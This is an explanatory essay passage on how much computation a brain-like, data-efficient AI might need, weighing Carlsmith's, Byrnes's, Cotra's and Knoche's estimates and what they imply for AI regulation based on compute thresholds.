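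The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related complaint that benchmarks tend to leave out messy work, because they need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. It compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The measure is the length of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a person would need. At OpenAI, that length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but two companies over a few months are a small sample, and their staff are still learning what to give the models.

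Progress on checkable tasks also helps explain Patel's change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. Patel now thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that the expert-level AI that was forecast for 2030 could arrive in 2027. Models would then help remove their own weaknesses as learners.

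That depends on whether AI research gives quick, clear feedback, like proving a theorem, or slow, uncertain feedback, like running a school. Lambert (2026), who trains open models, thinks it is some of each in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects AI to be better than any human within a few years at the engineering of running programs on thousands of processors. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Engineers can quickly tell whether a change makes a program run faster. It is harder to tell early on whether a new idea about learning is good, because such ideas often work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, as the warm-up with cellular automata did.

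## Would an AI that needed little data also need little computing power?

An AI that needed little data might still need a lot of computing power, because a learner can make up for a shortage of data by doing more computation on what it has. Suppose a model had 100 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, and was trained on the 200 million words (about 270 million tokens) a person takes in by adulthood. At six operations per parameter for each token, one pass through the text would take 1.6 × 10^23 operations. Q Labs made 256 passes to get its twelvefold saving in data, and the same number here would take 4 × 10^25 operations. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained on one pass through 40 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^27. The brain-sized model would therefore use 150,000 times less text but only about 30 times less computation, and nobody knows whether it would be intelligent.

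People might learn with far less computation than that. The usual way to find out is to estimate how much the brain does.

### How much computation does growing up take?

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The one he trusts most counts signals:

1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.
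2. Reproducing the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations.
3. The brain's work therefore comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. This range also leaves room for learning and for each neuron's "decision" about whether to fire.

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. His other methods give even wider ranges. For example, scaling up from artificial networks that predict the retina's output gives 10^16 to 10^20, while an older, simpler model of the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15.

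These figures describe an amount of computing power that would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder who counts them learns how many bricks are enough, but not whether a cleverer design would need fewer.

The table multiplies each rate by a billion seconds (about 32 years) and converts the total into running time on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, at its full speed of 83 trillion operations a second. The costs assume Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that each rent for $2.50 an hour and average 400 trillion operations a second.

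| Estimate of the brain's rate | Operations per second | Operations in a billion seconds | Time on one gaming card | Cost on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 10^22 | 4 years | $17,000 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10^14 | 10^23 | 38 years | $170,000 |
| Carlsmith, middle | 10^15 | 10^24 | 380 years | $1.7 million |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 10^26 | 38,000 years | $170 million |

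Even the highest total is less than a tenth of the computation that the model with 5 trillion parameters needs, and the middle one is about a thousandth. If these estimates are roughly right, people need less computation than the model as well as less data. But the table estimates the computation for a learning method that nobody has, and it leaves out memory.

A thousand rented chips could get through the middle total in about a month if they can share the work. Byrnes considers whether they could in a 2021 essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. Suppose there were ten copies of an AI with the mind of an eight-year-old, and one read about trucks, another watched a baking programme and a third built a sandcastle in virtual reality. Engineers would then need to merge the copies into one AI that knows everything the ten have learned. Today's neural networks routinely do something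 similar. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a brain-like method would allow it too, though some lessons have to come in order, such as multiplication before exponents. He also thinks 30 years is more than necessary, since the cleverest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults.

### The case for one graphics card

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimated a 75% chance that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He defined "human-level" as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and assumed researchers would have about three years to make the method efficient. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC sold in 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or better.

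Byrnes uses Carlsmith's calculation with lower inputs. He prefers the slower signalling rate and the smaller number of synapses, because the larger number doesn't account for the many neurons outside the cortex that have fewer connections. He also counts one operation per signal instead of up to 100. His result is 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, and the upper figure is close to what the card can do.

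He then suggests dividing by perhaps another 100, because engineers would run the brain's learning method directly, without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but takes far longer if it has to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator to do it. Byrnes's other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. Imitating it perfectly required a PC with a processor about 1,000 times as fast as the console's, but imitations good enough to play ran on PCs only about eight times as fast.

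Savings like these are plausible, but Byrnes says he offers no justification for the factor of 100. The people who wrote the rougher imitations also knew what the games were supposed to look like, so they could tell which details to leave out, whereas neuroscientists don't yet know which details of a neuron matter.

The card must also hold what the AI knows. Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model. GPT-3 would fit into about 100 gigabytes, and he thinks it has about 100 times as much such knowledge as a person. That gives 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes, or a little under 100 billion bits, for all of it. As a check, he notes that a person would have to permanently store 100 bits a second for 25 years to reach this total, which seems high to him. The total is also about 100 times Landauer's estimate of what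 people remember.

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, or nearly a trillion bits, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He left his odds unchanged and said he had already allowed some leeway. But an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system near the new limit would no longer fit on the card.

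His second correction matters more for learning. He had confused the amount of useful information in a brain with the capacity the brain needs. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case the evidence later supports one of them. Engineers could discard these and compress the rest after training, but the system would need the extra capacity while it learned. Byrnes thinks the brain uses this extra capacity less than 1% of the time, so it shouldn't slow down a finished AI much.

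### From running to training

Training an AI usually takes much more computation than running it. Byrnes cites an estimate that training an advanced AI of today's kind would take several hundred million times as much computation as running one copy for a year. A person takes about 20 years to become an engineer, so for a brain the ratio is only about 20. Byrnes infers that if one card can run a brain-like AI, it can also train one. However, training would take 20 years on a card that only just matched a brain's speed.

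In 2025 he went further and guessed that training would take about a thousandth of the computation that companies used for language models in 2022. He was comparing with GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 operations, so his guess comes to 2 × 10^22. An RTX 4090 would need nearly eight years at the speed in the table. It can run about ten times as fast on the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, which would cut the time to about nine months. Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and finish in a few weeks. Spread over a billion seconds, 2 × 10^22 operations is 2 × 10^13 a second, so his guess depends on a figure near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

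Byrnes says that if he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss one of the brain's important tricks and make up for it with brute force. He also worries that his argument about memory is confused, and that an AI may need to store something for every synapse, which would take 10 to 100 terabytes.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, says in his comments on Byrnes's estimate that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a few of the others, so a grid of its connections would be mostly zeros. The card would have to do about 10^17 operations a second to get 10^14 useful ones. It could instead fetch each synapse's value when a signal arrives, but then it would need to read about 10^14 bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can read only 10^12.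 By this calculation, running the AI would take about 100 cards.

Byrnes replies that a system with only 10 gigabytes of knowledge doesn't need to fetch a separate value for every synapse. Cannell answers that a system that stores its knowledge compactly must do more computation to use it. Byrnes estimates that a pass through GPT-3 takes about a tenth of the operations that the brain's language areas perform in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time it takes to think a thought. If the brain's bulky storage saved computation, he argues, the brain should have needed fewer operations than GPT-3. This is a weak test, since it assumes that one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as a human thought. Cannell says the difference is within the margin of error and adds that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. If he is right, the bulky storage may be part of why people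 can learn from so little data.

### Why Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight

The best-known use of Carlsmith's numbers is a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which tried to forecast when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The smallest is the "lifetime anchor", the computation a brain performs while growing up, which is about 10^24 operations. The largest is the "evolution anchor", the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons, which is about 10^41 operations.

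Cotra didn't use 10^24 directly. She multiplied it by about 1,000 to allow for engineers' being less efficient than nature, then ruled out some of the lowest values. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to her report, this brought the middle estimate to about 10^28, which would cost $17 billion at the prices in the table. Even then, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Byrnes's 2021 essay answers four of her reasons:

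| Cotra's reason | Byrnes's answer |
|---|---|
| Judging by known neural networks, an AI trained with so little computation would need both a design much more efficient than the brain and training tasks that give feedback within seconds. | A different learning method would follow different scaling laws. |
| DeepMind's AlphaStar used 10^23 operations in 2019. If ten times as much were enough, a rich company would already have built such an AI. | No company can run a method that nobody has discovered. |
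| Today's models need far more data than a person gets. | A method like the brain's would need about as little data as the brain does. |
| Machines usually take 10 to 100,000 times as much energy to make or run as their natural counterparts. | Carlsmith has already converted the brain's work into computer operations, so a further penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. |

The first three answers all depend on the assumption that the brain uses a fundamentally different method and that people will discover it. Byrnes says he is assuming this for the sake of argument. If researchers have to improve today's networks instead, Cotra's reasons still apply.

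His answer to the fourth is stronger, because counting operations already accounts for the difference between cells and chips, but it doesn't account for differences in software. Engineers could write a working learning program that needs 1,000 times as many operations as the brain's, just as a badly written program can take hours to sort a list that a good one sorts in seconds. But Byrnes expects that after a few years of improvement, the program would need fewer operations than a simulation of the brain.

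### Does saving data usually cost computation?

Knoche argues that an AI that needed little data would still need a lot of computing power. Extra passes over the data, ensembles and synthetic text all require more computation per real word, and planning in a world model requires more per real action. Replacing inherited drives would also take a lot of computation if engineers had to search for substitutes. Knoche concludes that training a general AI would probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics card offers. This estimate is a judgement based on known methods, not a calculation.

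Knoche accepts that some improvements save both data and computation. His main example was the warm-up on cellular automata, which lost most of its advantage in the October 2026 retest. Without that example, his argument that saving one usually takes more of the other looks slightly stronger.

He also considers whether the brain adjusts its connections with less computation than backpropagation, the standard method in AI. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the network to determine how to change each parameter. Brains probably can't do this exactly, so neuroscientists have proposed alternatives that suit living cells. Many of these run the network several times before each change or need extra networks, and so far none matches backpropagation on large AI models. This makes it less likely that copying the brain's learning rule would save computation on ordinary chips, although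 the right rule may not be among the proposals.

The brain's size may be another example of the trade-off between data and computation, since a larger brain could evolve more easily than a longer childhood. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* infers that a much smaller network might reach the same level of ability with more data and less computation. If so, AI companies are right to train on so much text.

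Byrnes replied to Knoche that he expects low computing needs mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does, not because of sample efficiency. He agrees that it would be consistent to think of the brain as an enormous language model that needs less data because it uses more computation, but he doesn't believe it, partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Studying known methods can't settle this, because his argument is about a method that nobody has found. Knoche admits that he may be failing to imagine other possible methods.

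### Which numbers drive the disagreement?

The estimate of total computation depends much more on the brain's computing rate than on the number of years counted. Carlsmith's range for the rate spans a factor of 10,000, while counting 15 years instead of 32 only halves the total.

The widest disagreement is over how well engineers would turn the brain's method into software. Byrnes would divide the brain-based estimate by about 100, while Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000, a 100,000-fold difference. No experiment has measured this because it would require a working version of the method, so the question may stay open until somebody builds one. Better neuroscience could still narrow the range of estimates for the brain's computing rate.

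Memory alone could determine how much hardware an AI needs. An AI that needs to store only 10 gigabytes would fit easily on one gaming graphics card, but one that needs a byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take more than 4,000 such cards just to store them, even if it needed little computation.

### What it means for regulation

Some AI laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A California law from 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26. Governments could also track large data centres, which are hard to hide.

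If Byrnes is right, such rules would miss the systems that worry him most. He expects tens of thousands of people and firms around the world could train one. About 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards had already been sold by January 2023. He thinks tracking data centres would help only slightly. He also sees little hope of stopping the research that leads to the method, because it consists of small experiments that people publish freely online.

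Knoche thinks rules based on computing power will continue to work for training. He is much less sure they will work for running a finished model, which might fit on a gaming card even if training it took more hardware. A model running on such a card probably couldn't improve itself much there, but it could still be dangerous. Similarly, Byrnes expects somebody to leak the parameters eventually, even if only a few closely watched companies could train these systems. Adapting a leaked model takes far less computation than training one.

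The existing thresholds might fail even if Knoche is right. A thousand RTX 4090s running at full speed for a year would perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the European limit. At the prices in the table, that would cost around $4.5 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human lifetime is even lower. The thresholds would apply to such a system only if its training took several times more computation than Knoche's minimum. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but the new limits would also cover many ordinary models.

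Any threshold also weakens as methods improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's March 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, cites an estimate that better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year. Cotra had expected an improvement of about 30% a year. If the faster pace continued and applied to a new kind of learner, a system that needed 1,000 gaming cards today would need only one in a little over six years, by early 2033. Nobody knows whether either condition will hold.
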